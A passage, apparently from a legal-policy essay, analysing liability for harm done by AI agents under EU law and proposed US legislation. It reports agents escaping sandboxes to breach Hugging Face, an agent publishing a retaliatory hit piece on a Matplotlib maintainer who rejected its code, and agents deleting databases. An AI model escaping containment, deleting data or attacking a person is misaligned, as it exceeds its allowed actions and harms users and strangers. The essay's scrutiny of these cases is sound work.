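These failures also affect customers who follow the advice. If the clinic had set up the recommended sandbox correctly and the agent had escaped anyway, the developer could not blame the clinic for running the agent on its main server. The developer would probably bear most of the fault, unless the clinic had been careless in some other way. The clinic's contract might still prevent it from recovering its own losses, but the web shop's owner would have a stronger case against the developer.

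If a developer promises in its advice that a sandbox will contain its agent, it invites the kind of claim Bonta has made about OpenAI's safety statements. It would be safer and more accurate to say that a sandbox reduces the danger, and to explain which settings the sandbox depends on and what the agent might do if it escaped.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Unlike the Hugging Face breach, a smaller incident in February 2026 involved a user as well as a developer and a stranger. It also involved a sandbox that apparently worked. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an agent that used the name MJ Rathbun, because the project required a human to take responsibility for such contributions. The agent then researched him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity.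 Shambaugh described the episode on his blog in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

The agent's user later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's follow-up post, the user said they had set up the agent with OpenClaw as an experiment in contributing to scientific software. They denied telling it to attack him. The agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the user's personal data away from it. The user had given it a written personality that encouraged strong opinions and told it not to back down, and left it running for six days after its post attacking Shambaugh appeared.

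So the user had followed the usual advice. The sandbox protected the user's files but not Shambaugh, because an agent needs only an internet connection and an account to publish an article about somebody. A sandbox also mainly protects the user when an agent sends email or posts on social media. Shambaugh would have needed a different safeguard, such as a rule that a person must approve any post about a named individual.

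Shambaugh's most natural claim would be against the user, for defamation. He would have to show that the post made a false statement of fact, and much of it was opinion about his motives, which American law usually protects. If a court considered him a public figure in the dispute, he would also have to prove actual malice. A user who had not read the post before it went online would have a good defense on that point, though a weaker one after learning what it said. There is no public sign that Shambaugh sued anyone.

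A claim against OpenClaw's developers would be harder. Their license would not bind Shambaugh, so they would argue instead that product liability generally applies to commercial sellers, not to people who give software away. They would also argue that the user chose the agent's personality, accounts and level of supervision. The user said the agent switched between models from several companies, which would make it difficult to hold any one company responsible.

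Unlike OpenAI, OpenClaw's developers could also blame a user. If they had clearly warned that an unsupervised agent might publish attacks on real people, a jury deciding a negligence claim might put 90 percent of the fault on the user. In a state where each party pays only for its own share of the fault, Shambaugh could collect only a tenth of his damages from the developers, and he would have to identify the user to collect the rest.

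## The European Union's rules on defective and unfinished software

In the European Union, the developer of a defective agent cannot pay an injured stranger less because the user ignored a warning. This rule is in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product liability law that replaces one from 1985. It covers products that companies first supply in the EU after December 8, 2026. The original date, December 9, would have left products launched that day under neither law, so *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May.

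A directive works through national laws, and the 27 member states have until December 9 to pass theirs. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. If a state is late, a victim there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, but judges must still interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

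An agent that was on sale before the start date stays under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software, unless its developer substantially modifies it. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, an update is substantial if it increases the danger and changes what the product does in a way the developer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. An update that let an agent run commands it could previously only suggest would probably qualify.

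### Software as a product

The directive defines software as a product, while American courts have not settled whether it is one. According to recital 13, the definition applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles but are not binding.) The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

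Under the same recital, information is not a product. The judge in *Garcia* drew a similar distinction between an app and the ideas expressed in it. Whether the rules cover a chatbot's false answer is therefore open to argument. An agent that deletes files does its damage by running, so its victim has a safer claim than someone harmed by a false answer.

The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. If a deployer builds a defective model into its own service, the victim can claim the whole amount from either the deployer or the model's developer. Where the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorized representative. A deployer therefore has no defence against an injured customer in the fact that the model inside its finished service was only a preview.

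### Whether a warning can make an agent safe

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's labelling and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, and its ability to keep learning after release. A preview label and advice to run an agent in a sandbox are therefore relevant evidence.

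Warnings are seldom enough, however. The European Union states in recital 31 that they "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". A developer could point to the word "otherwise" and argue that the sandbox is part of the agent's intended use, so an agent that is safe in a sandbox is not defective.

That argument has two problems. First, courts have to ask what safety the public at large may expect, and the public includes people who will never see the sandbox advice. Second, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The recital's example is a machine operator who loses concentration, and Claude Code users who approve nearly every permission request closely resemble that operator. A warning should count for more where no design could remove the danger, or where a user acted so recklessly that no developer would expect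 it.

This is close to the position of Comment l in the American Restatement, but a European victim does not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Evidence of one would help but would not be enough alone, because Article 7 prevents a court from calling a product defective solely because a better one is available or the maker later improved it. For example, a claimant who showed that OpenAI shipped Codex with its sandbox on would still have to persuade the court that such defaults had changed what people are entitled to expect from any coding agent.

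A general notice that AI can behave unpredictably will probably do even less to reduce a manufacturer's liability. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes.

### Whether a preview is on the market

The directive has no exception for beta software. A company places a product on the market when it first supplies the product for use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A research preview that an AI company offers to the public almost certainly meets this definition, even if the terms forbid production use.

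It is less clear whether the directive covers a small trial with selected testers, because the developer could argue that it was still making the product. But the directive also applies when a company first uses a product commercially in the EU without having put it on the market, and a company that makes a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. Internal tests like the ones in which OpenAI's agents escaped could therefore fall under the directive if a company ran them in Europe. Hugging Face could not have claimed under it, because only natural persons can.

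Developers update preview versions often, and they remain responsible for defects that the updates cause. A manufacturer normally escapes liability for a defect that arose after release. It loses that defense if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. It is not responsible for the lack of a security update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

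The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This exemption would probably protect OpenClaw's volunteers in Europe, whatever their license said about liability. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software or collects personal data for purposes other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company built OpenClaw into an office assistant and sold it, the company, not the volunteers, would be liable for defects in OpenClaw's code.

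### What the user, the patient and the shop owner could recover

Article 15 prevents a company from using a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person. It also stops member states from capping that liability by law. Anthropic's $1,000 liability limit for previews and OpenAI's refusal of any liability for betas would not affect a claim under the directive, even if the claimant had accepted the terms.

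The claimant's own carelessness still counts. Under Article 13, a court may reduce the compensation, or refuse it, if the injured person was partly at fault. Suppose a father ignores clear advice to use a sandbox and lets an agent sort the family photographs on his laptop. The agent deletes them, and a specialist charges €2,000 to recover them. If a court finds the agent defective and the father 40 percent at fault, the developer owes him:

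60% × €2,000 = €1,200

If he had a backup and could restore the photographs for nothing, he would have no material loss to claim for.

Strangers and the user's customers are better protected, because Article 13 also provides that a third party's act or omission does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. Suppose the clinic is in Hungary, the patient's losses come to €1 million, and a judge finds the clinic 70 percent to blame for running the agent on its main server. If the agent was defective, the developer owes the patient the full €1 million. Under Florida's rule, by contrast, Tesla owed the Key Largo victims only its own third of their compensation.

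The developer may then try to recover €700,000 from the clinic, and its advice to use a sandbox would be useful evidence in that dispute. The outcome depends on national law, because the directive's right of recourse covers only claims among manufacturers, importers and the other businesses it makes liable. An indemnity in the developer's terms might also help, since Article 15 protects only the injured person. But the developer bears the risk that the clinic cannot pay, whereas the patient would bear it in an American state where each defendant owes only its own share of the damages.

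The clinic itself cannot claim compensation under the directive for its billing records. The directive compensates only natural persons, and the clinic is a company. Article 6 also covers the destruction of data only if they "are not used for professional purposes", which would rule out a claim by a sole trader too. Recital 22 adds that data used only partly for work are also excluded. The directive treats physical property more generously, so a freelancer who used a laptop for both family and clients could claim for damage to the laptop but not for a client database on it.

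If PocketOS had been a European firm, it would have been in the same position as the clinic. A claim by the web shop's owner would also fail, because lost sales are pure economic loss, which does not trigger liability under the directive. A claim by Scott Shambaugh would fail too, because Article 6 does not list damage to reputation as a compensable loss.

| Victim | Loss | Claim under the directive | Effect of an ignored warning |
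|---|---|---|---|
| Father using an agent at home | Private photographs | Yes | May reduce or defeat the claim |
| Clinic | Billing records | No | Matters only under other national law |
| Clinic's patient | Physical injury | Yes | No reduction, but may help the developer recover from the clinic |
| Web shop's owner | Lost sales | No | Matters only under other national law |

Businesses can still sue under national contract or negligence law, which the directive does not change. Disclaimers and liability caps matter again in those claims, although some countries restrict them. German courts usually refuse to enforce standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence, even between businesses. In 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that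 it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Industry's objections

Technology trade associations objected to much of this during the negotiations. They argued that strict liability suits mass-produced goods better than software, because software always contains bugs and developers keep improving it after release. They also argued that strict liability would discourage small developers in particular.

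A bug creates liability only if it makes the product less safe than people are entitled to expect and causes one of the listed kinds of damage. A manufacturer that builds a small supplier's software into its product may also agree not to seek repayment from that supplier. This does not help a start-up that sells its own agent to consumers.

The rules on evidence drew more criticism. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what must be proved is likely. Industry called this a reversal of the burden of proof. The European Union replies in recital 48 that the claimant still has to show likelihood and that the manufacturer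 can contest every element.

The rule seems fair for agents, because the developer usually holds the logs and the victim may not know which model was running. The objection is stronger where a country goes further than the directive. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and that judges may have to decide whether the two countries can do this. The firm, which advises businesses, also warns that companies could have to disclose messages from their in-house lawyers, which many member states do not treat as confidential. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. A manufacturer can also demand evidence from the claimant, such as a record of the settings a user had changed.

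Article 11 gives developers a defense if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defense. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products. A preview label does little to support the defense, because it shows that the developer had not finished looking for faults, while the court has to decide whether anyone could have found them. A specific warning that the agent might delete files could even defeat the defense, because it would prove that the developer knew of the danger.

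The objection most relevant to usage warnings is that a developer must pay for damage its customer could have prevented by following instructions. The usual reply is that the developer can change the default settings, buy insurance and raise prices to cover the cost, while the injured stranger can do none of these. This reply is persuasive when the developer left out a feasible safeguard, but less so when the developer supplied one and a customer with no money switched it off. Even then, the developer could argue that an agent with a sensible default was not defective, and would owe nothing if it won, so a safer default is a better defense under the directive than a better warning.

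Nobody yet knows how much the new rules will cost. The Commission has to report on their costs and benefits, and on the availability of product liability insurance, by December 9, 2030.

### Beta software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's most direct rule on beta labels is in another law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act. It sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and it applies without national legislation. Products must have a secure default configuration, which could be important for an agent that comes with its sandbox off. Companies that break the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

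Article 4 lets companies release unfinished software that does not meet the requirements, but only for the limited time needed for testing. They must also display a visible sign making clear that the software does not comply with the Act and will be available only for testing. The exception does not cover safety components under other EU product laws.

Recital 37 lists alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates as examples of unfinished software. Before releasing one, the manufacturer should assess the risks and meet the security requirements as far as possible. The manufacturer should also deal with vulnerabilities and should not force users to upgrade to a test version.

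A label such as "research preview" would not satisfy Article 4 by itself, because it does not indicate that the software fails to comply with the Act. A company also could not easily use the exception for a preview that it sells for everyday business, as Google Cloud does with some of its paid previews. The Act sets no maximum number of days for testing, so a developer that changes its agent every week might claim that testing never ends, but this would be hard to maintain if it encouraged customers in its advertisements to run their offices on the agent. A preview that meets all the security requirements does not need the exception, so its developer may sell it for any purpose and under any label.

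The time limit is meant to stop manufacturers from avoiding a duty by never declaring a product finished. They normally have to handle vulnerabilities in finished products for at least five years.

Many agents may fall outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the Commission adopted on July 27, explains that the Act usually does not cover software that runs remotely. The Act would normally cover a coding agent that a customer installs. It could also cover the model behind the agent, running on the developer's servers, if the developer designed the model and the agent could not work without it. The Act probably would not cover an agent that people use only through a website, although the liability directive would still apply to that agent.

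The Act also excludes products that a company makes for its own use, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), so it would not cover a developer's internal tests. For open-source software, Orrick reports that the Commission does not regard a free "community version" as placed on the market merely because its maker also sells a nearly identical paid one. A company that offers both has lighter duties for the free version. The guidance is not binding and interprets only the Cyber Resilience Act, but a court might find it useful when deciding what counts as commercial under the liability directive.

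The first parts of the Act took effect in June and September 2026, according to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Since September 11, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Most other duties start on December 11, 2027, so the conditions on beta releases will have little practical effect until then. Software already on the market by that date has to meet the security requirements only if its maker substantially modifies it later.

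Article 4 stops member states from blocking the release of a test version, but it does not protect the developer from claims for damages. The European Commission describes the Act and the liability directive as complementary. Under the directive, if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule, such as one in the Act, and the rule is meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court must presume the product defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

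Suppose that in 2028 a developer sells a non-compliant beta agent for household use, and an attacker hides instructions in an email that make the agent delete a family's photographs. The family could rely on the presumption. A developer that had followed the testing rules would have a better reply, because the Act allowed it to release the software in that state, but its own notice would still be evidence that the agent did not meet the normal security standard. The presumption would be harder to use if the agent had deleted the photographs through a simple mistake, because the Act covers security rather than all software failures.

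### Testing under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts an AI system on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer can rely on the exemption when it tries out an agent on simulated clinic records, but probably not when it gives the agent to working clinics.

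Releasing an agent to the public usually ends the AI Act's exemption for testing, even if the agent is labelled a preview, because the Act defines placing on the market in much the same way as the liability directive and includes free supply. This matters less for many agents that tidy files or write code, since the Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants.

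The AI Act allows a developer to test some high-risk systems on real people before release. The developer needs a plan approved by the authorities and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. The test may normally last six months and can be extended once for another six. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. An agent that permanently deletes records would struggle to meet this condition. The developer remains liable under ordinary EU and national law for any damage the test causes.

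## American statutes and bills on AI liability

Congress has passed no counterpart to the European directive. California has a statute that limits who can blame an AI system in court, and two U.S. Senate bills would give warnings opposite effects. One would stop developers from using contracts to escape liability. The other would give a developer immunity from some claims for disclosing its product's limits.

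### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, took effect on January 1, 2026. It added Civil Code section 1714.46, which bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed somebody from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the web shop's owner sued in California, neither the developer nor the clinic could argue in its defense that the agent had logged in to the shop's network on its own.

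The statute keeps every other defense, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. It also lets a defendant present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The developer can still argue that the clinic ignored its sandbox advice, and the clinic can reply that the developer left the sandbox off. Neither can ask the jury to assign a percentage of fault to the agent, because it is not a legal person.

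The bill's history helps explain why these defenses survived. TechNet, a technology industry association, objected that the bill would remove arguments about "foreseeability, design diligence, and user error" and so amount to strict liability. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) records that the state senate amended the bill to clarify that other defenses and evidence of comparative fault remained available, which answers most of TechNet's objection.

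The same document describes a company that skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. A car using the software accelerates at an unmarked road closure and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian would still have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. The company could still blame the carmaker for leaving out a manual override, but not the software's "decision" to accelerate.

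The analysis suggests that the pedestrian's recovery would fall in proportion to other parties' fault. In California this is true only of noneconomic damages, such as those for pain. Defendants are jointly liable for economic damages, such as medical bills. Suppose the clinic's patient wins a negligence claim for $600,000 in economic and $400,000 in noneconomic damages, and the jury finds the developer 30 percent at fault and the clinic 70 percent. If the clinic cannot pay, the developer owes:

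$600,000 + 30% × $400,000 = $720,000

If the developer had hidden its sandbox advice and the jury had put the developer's share at 45 percent, it would owe $780,000. Displaying the advice prominently would save it $60,000, or $150,000 if the clinic could pay its own share.

The hardest question under AB 316 is how to separate an AI's autonomy from the foreseeability of the harm it causes. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that AI "acted unforeseeably", yet the statute expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability. A developer that says nobody could have predicted its agent would search for a password comes close to making the forbidden argument. Courts will probably allow evidence of what a careful developer could have known, but not a claim that the agent's independence is itself an excuse. A detailed usage warning would weaken any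 argument that the harm was unforeseeable.

AB 316 may not change many results. The Assembly's analysis calls it "largely preemptive" because no court had tested the autonomy defense. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some developers had tried that defense, but its main example is Air Canada, which was a deployer. The firm expects records of testing, monitoring and human oversight to matter more now that defendants must rely on other defenses. It contrasts AB 316 with a Texas law, effective the same day, that emphasizes intentional misconduct.

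AB 316 also leaves contracts alone. The clinic would still face the disclaimer and the liability cap it had accepted.

### The AI LEAD Act: restricting waivers

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on September 29, 2025. American courts have not yet settled whether AI systems are products, but the bill would treat all of them as products. A victim could sue in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for such a defect no matter how careful it had been, even to a victim who had no contract with it.

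Section 201 would prohibit terms that waive a right, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm the Act covers. Courts could not enforce them. OpenAI's disclaimer of all liability for betas would almost certainly fail, and clauses that force customers into arbitration probably would too. A cap of 12 months' fees is harder to judge, since the section prohibits only unreasonable limits.

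An adequate warning would still defeat a claim that the developer had failed to warn, and a developer would not have to warn adults about a risk that is "open and obvious" to an ordinary user. But the rule on dangerous defects also covers products that people have "misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Users often approve requests without reading them, so a developer would struggle to argue that it could not foresee someone skipping the sandbox.

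A clear restriction on use could still shift liability to the clinic. The bill counts anyone who uses or operates an AI system as a deployer, which would include the clinic. A deployer that "intentionally misuses" a system contrary to its intended use would be liable as if it were the developer. If the developer had specified that the agent was only for use in a sandbox, the patient could argue that the clinic had misused it. That argument would be strong if the office manager had read and rejected the advice, but weak if the manager had never noticed it. If the developer had specified no intended use, a court would infer one from how the developer had marketed and distributed the agent.

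A court would have to dismiss the claims against a deployer that had neither misused nor substantially modified the system, as long as the developer was in the case and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer might have to pay instead. A clinic that relied on a start-up's preview agent would take on the risk that the start-up goes bankrupt.

The drafting is ambiguous when both the developer and the deployer are at fault. Each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused, but joint and several liability normally covers the whole award. Courts would have to decide whether the developer owed all of it or only its own share.

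The bill covers "financial or reputational injury", which would avoid the economic loss rule and give Scott Shambaugh a possible claim over the agent's post about him. Its other gap is that it may not let companies sue. Its headings refer to harm to businesses as well as consumers, but the section that creates the right to sue mentions only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, and courts usually read "individual" to mean a human being. On that reading, the clinic and the web shop could not sue under the bill if they were companies. The clinic could still benefit from the ban on waivers, because the ban also protects claims under state law.

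In the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley argue that AI companies often prioritize releasing products quickly over designing them safely. Their main examples are chatbots linked to teenagers' deaths, but the argument also applies to the coding agents that shipped with their sandboxes off. Supporters add that product liability law already covers products ranging from car brakes to aspirin.

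The law firm Barnes & Thornburg questions whether it is fair to apply the Act to harm that happened before its enactment, since a developer cannot go back and add a safeguard. Reason, a libertarian magazine and also a critic of the Act, suggested in October 2025 that *Garcia* and a similar suit against OpenAI could soon clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care. But the parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so that case will not provide an answer.

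The bill would also bring less predictability than its sponsors promise, because states could still adopt stronger protections and companies would have to follow different rules in different states. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the bill as setting a minimum level of protection for victims, and counts about 100 AI measures that 38 states enacted in 2025.

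### The RISE Act: disclosure as a shield

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" was using the product to serve a client. This means someone with a license and a duty of care to clients, such as a doctor or lawyer, who exercises independent judgment. To qualify, the developer would have to:

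- publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations
- publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behavior, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety
- give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses

The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product can fail. It would lose its immunity if it missed that deadline and the delay caused harm. The immunity would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

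A "research preview" label would not meet these conditions, because it does not describe how the product fails. Advice to use a sandbox could be part of the required documentation if the developer also explained what the agent might do without one.

The immunity would also cover claims by people who had never seen the documents. Suppose a doctor uses an agent to update a patient's allergy list during a consultation, and the agent overwrites an entry. The patient could not sue the developer for ordinary negligence if the developer had met the bill's conditions.

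The existing rule closest to the RISE Act covers prescription drugs. In most states, a drug company can satisfy its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. The Act would go further by barring claims that a safer design was available.

The developer would get no immunity in the original example, because an office manager is not a licensed professional and tidying files is not a professional service to a client. Most programmers have no license either, so the bill would rarely apply to coding agents. Its definition of "error" also suits chatbots better than agents. The definition covers false, misleading or incomplete output and actions, and failure at a task the product represents itself as able to do. A deletion clearly fits only the last part.

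Sen. Cynthia Lummis argues that her bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). She believes that professionals should stand behind their advice and that they need information about AI tools to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, calls this kind of immunity a "carrot" for openness, in contrast to the "stick" of liability. Trading immunity for openness is more reasonable when a lawyer can check a draft contract than when an agent changes thousands of records before anyone looks.

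The main objection is that a developer could describe a dangerous fault instead of fixing it. A court might call that reckless if the fault was serious and the repair cheap, but the developer would not be liable for ordinary carelessness. The patient would then depend on a malpractice claim against the doctor. If the doctor had followed the documentation and checked the record with reasonable care, that claim could also fail, leaving the patient without compensation.

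| | AB 316 | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force in California | Senate bill, not passed | Senate bill, not passed |
| Effect of a specific warning | Evidence about fault and foreseeability | May defeat a warning claim, but not a design claim | Helps the developer qualify for immunity |
| Developer's liability cap | Not affected | Unenforceable if unreasonable | Not affected |
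| Patient's claim against the developer | Allowed | Allowed | Barred if a licensed professional used the agent to treat the patient and the developer met the conditions |

### The Senate's response to agents that hack

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, which focused mainly on the breach at Hugging Face. Hawley summarized the rule he wants as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

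Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to impose criminal and civil liability. According to 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would make operators liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking, and developers liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against it.

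The bill's "should have known" standard for developers would help strangers harmed by AI agents because it is close to negligence. Under California's computer-crime statute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes the plan as liability for "reckless design", which would be harder to prove than negligence, so how much the bill would help strangers depends heavily on its final wording.

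A usage warning could worsen the user's position under this bill. If the developer had clearly warned the clinic that the agent might break into other networks if run without a sandbox, a prosecutor or the web shop's owner could use the warning as evidence of what the clinic knew. The developer would still need to show that it had taken reasonable precautions, and a warning that users often ignore might not count as one.

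Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already hold AI companies accountable. He warned that hacking laws may fail when a prosecutor must prove human intent, and recommended strict liability for developers. Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more concerned about falling behind China. A day earlier, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but a moral commitment does not give victims grounds to sue.

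News reports differ on whether the senators had formally introduced the bill by October 1. Roll Call described it as upcoming, but Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it. The bill was not law in December.

A week after the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers for harm their agents cause, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

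### State rules on chatbot disclaimers

A New York bill from 2025, S7263, would make a chatbot's operator liable if the chatbot gave advice that only a licensed professional may give. The operator could not escape liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a machine. The bill was still pending in early 2026. It covers advice rather than actions, so it would help someone who followed a chatbot's medical advice but not the clinic whose records disappeared.

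California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for social conversation, to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a user could reasonably mistake it for a human. Users injured by a violation can sue. The statute does not make the disclosure a defense or relieve operators of their duties under other laws, so an operator that displayed the required notice could still face a claim over the chatbot's design.

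The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for states. It would void contracts between businesses that shift liability from a frontier developer, meaning one that makes the most advanced models, to others. For example, OpenAI could not enforce an indemnity that made a deployer pay for harm caused by a defective OpenAI agent. The model bill has no legal force unless a legislature adopts it.

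### Proposals to override state law

Most of the rules that would decide the clinic's case are state law, so a federal law that displaced them could change the result without mentioning warnings. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would block some state AI laws for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft covered laws "targeting the development of AI models". AB 316 would have a good chance of remaining in force because it concerns what defendants may argue after harm and applies to users as well as developers. Ordinary negligence law would be even more likely to remain in force.

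Senators discussed a broader exchange in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the plan would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A duty that only the government could enforce would not compensate the patient or the shop owner. If the law also displaced AB 316, defendants could again try to blame the agent.

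Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers and displace some state AI rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) points out that the draft would let states give more protection and might leave much of their general consumer law in place.

Under the White House's legislative framework, as The Fulcrum summarizes it, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. This is the idea that could help developers most. It would not affect the clinic's case if "misuse" meant only deliberate wrongdoing, such as using an agent to steal. But if misuse included ignoring instructions, the developer could use its sandbox advice to defeat the patient's claim completely, rather than just reduce its share of the damages.

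None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act were still in committee in the middle of the year, and news outlets have reported no vote on either since. The RISE Act's start date, December 1, 2025, has passed. Pending bills expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Durbin and Lummis are both leaving the Senate then, so other senators would have to reintroduce their bills.

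## What labels and warnings do to safety investment

With the federal bills stalled, a developer deciding whether to build a sandbox into its agent has to work from the current rules. A sandbox benefits the developer partly by reducing the damages it has to pay, so a label or warning that shifts the loss to someone else gives it less reason to build one. Economists and legal scholars have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly using drivers and pedestrians as examples.

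### The cheapest way to prevent an accident

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should try to minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the loss on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident most cheaply. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the loss it prevents, without an official having to order it.

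A different party could most easily have prevented each of the three database deletions: Alexey Grigorev in his own case, Replit in Jason Lemkin's, and probably Railway in the PocketOS case. Terms that make the user responsible for everything an agent does would therefore put at least one of these losses, and probably two, on the wrong party.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) points out that Calabresi's idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. Often both have to take care. A developer can restrict what an agent may delete, but the user still has to keep backups. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, therefore models society's aim as minimizing:

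x + y + p(x, y) × h

Here x is what the developer spends on care and y is what the user spends. The probability of an accident, p, falls as either spends more, and h is the harm.

If the developer paid for every loss whatever the user did, users would have no financial reason to be careful. Shavell shows that several ordinary liability rules avoid this, including comparative fault. A user who expects the developer to be careful will bear any loss alone, and so takes care. A developer that expects users to be careful also takes care, because it would have to pay the whole loss if it were careless.

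This result depends on courts setting the right standard of care and on both parties responding to it. Many users of agents do not respond. A rule about fault will not make someone who approves requests out of habit read them more closely. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that monitoring, a standard remedy when one person acts for another, will work well for agents that operate at great speed and scale. If many users will be careless under any rule, the developer can expect to share the blame with them, and its spending on safety depends on the size of its share.

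### A worked example

Suppose an agent running without a sandbox has a 2 percent chance each year of causing its user a $100,000 loss, and a sandbox cuts that chance to 0.2 percent. The sandbox reduces the expected loss from $2,000 a year to $200. Setting it up takes $200 worth of the user's time each year.

If the developer only recommends a sandbox and 30 percent of users comply, the average expected loss is:

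30% × $200 + 70% × $2,000 = $1,460

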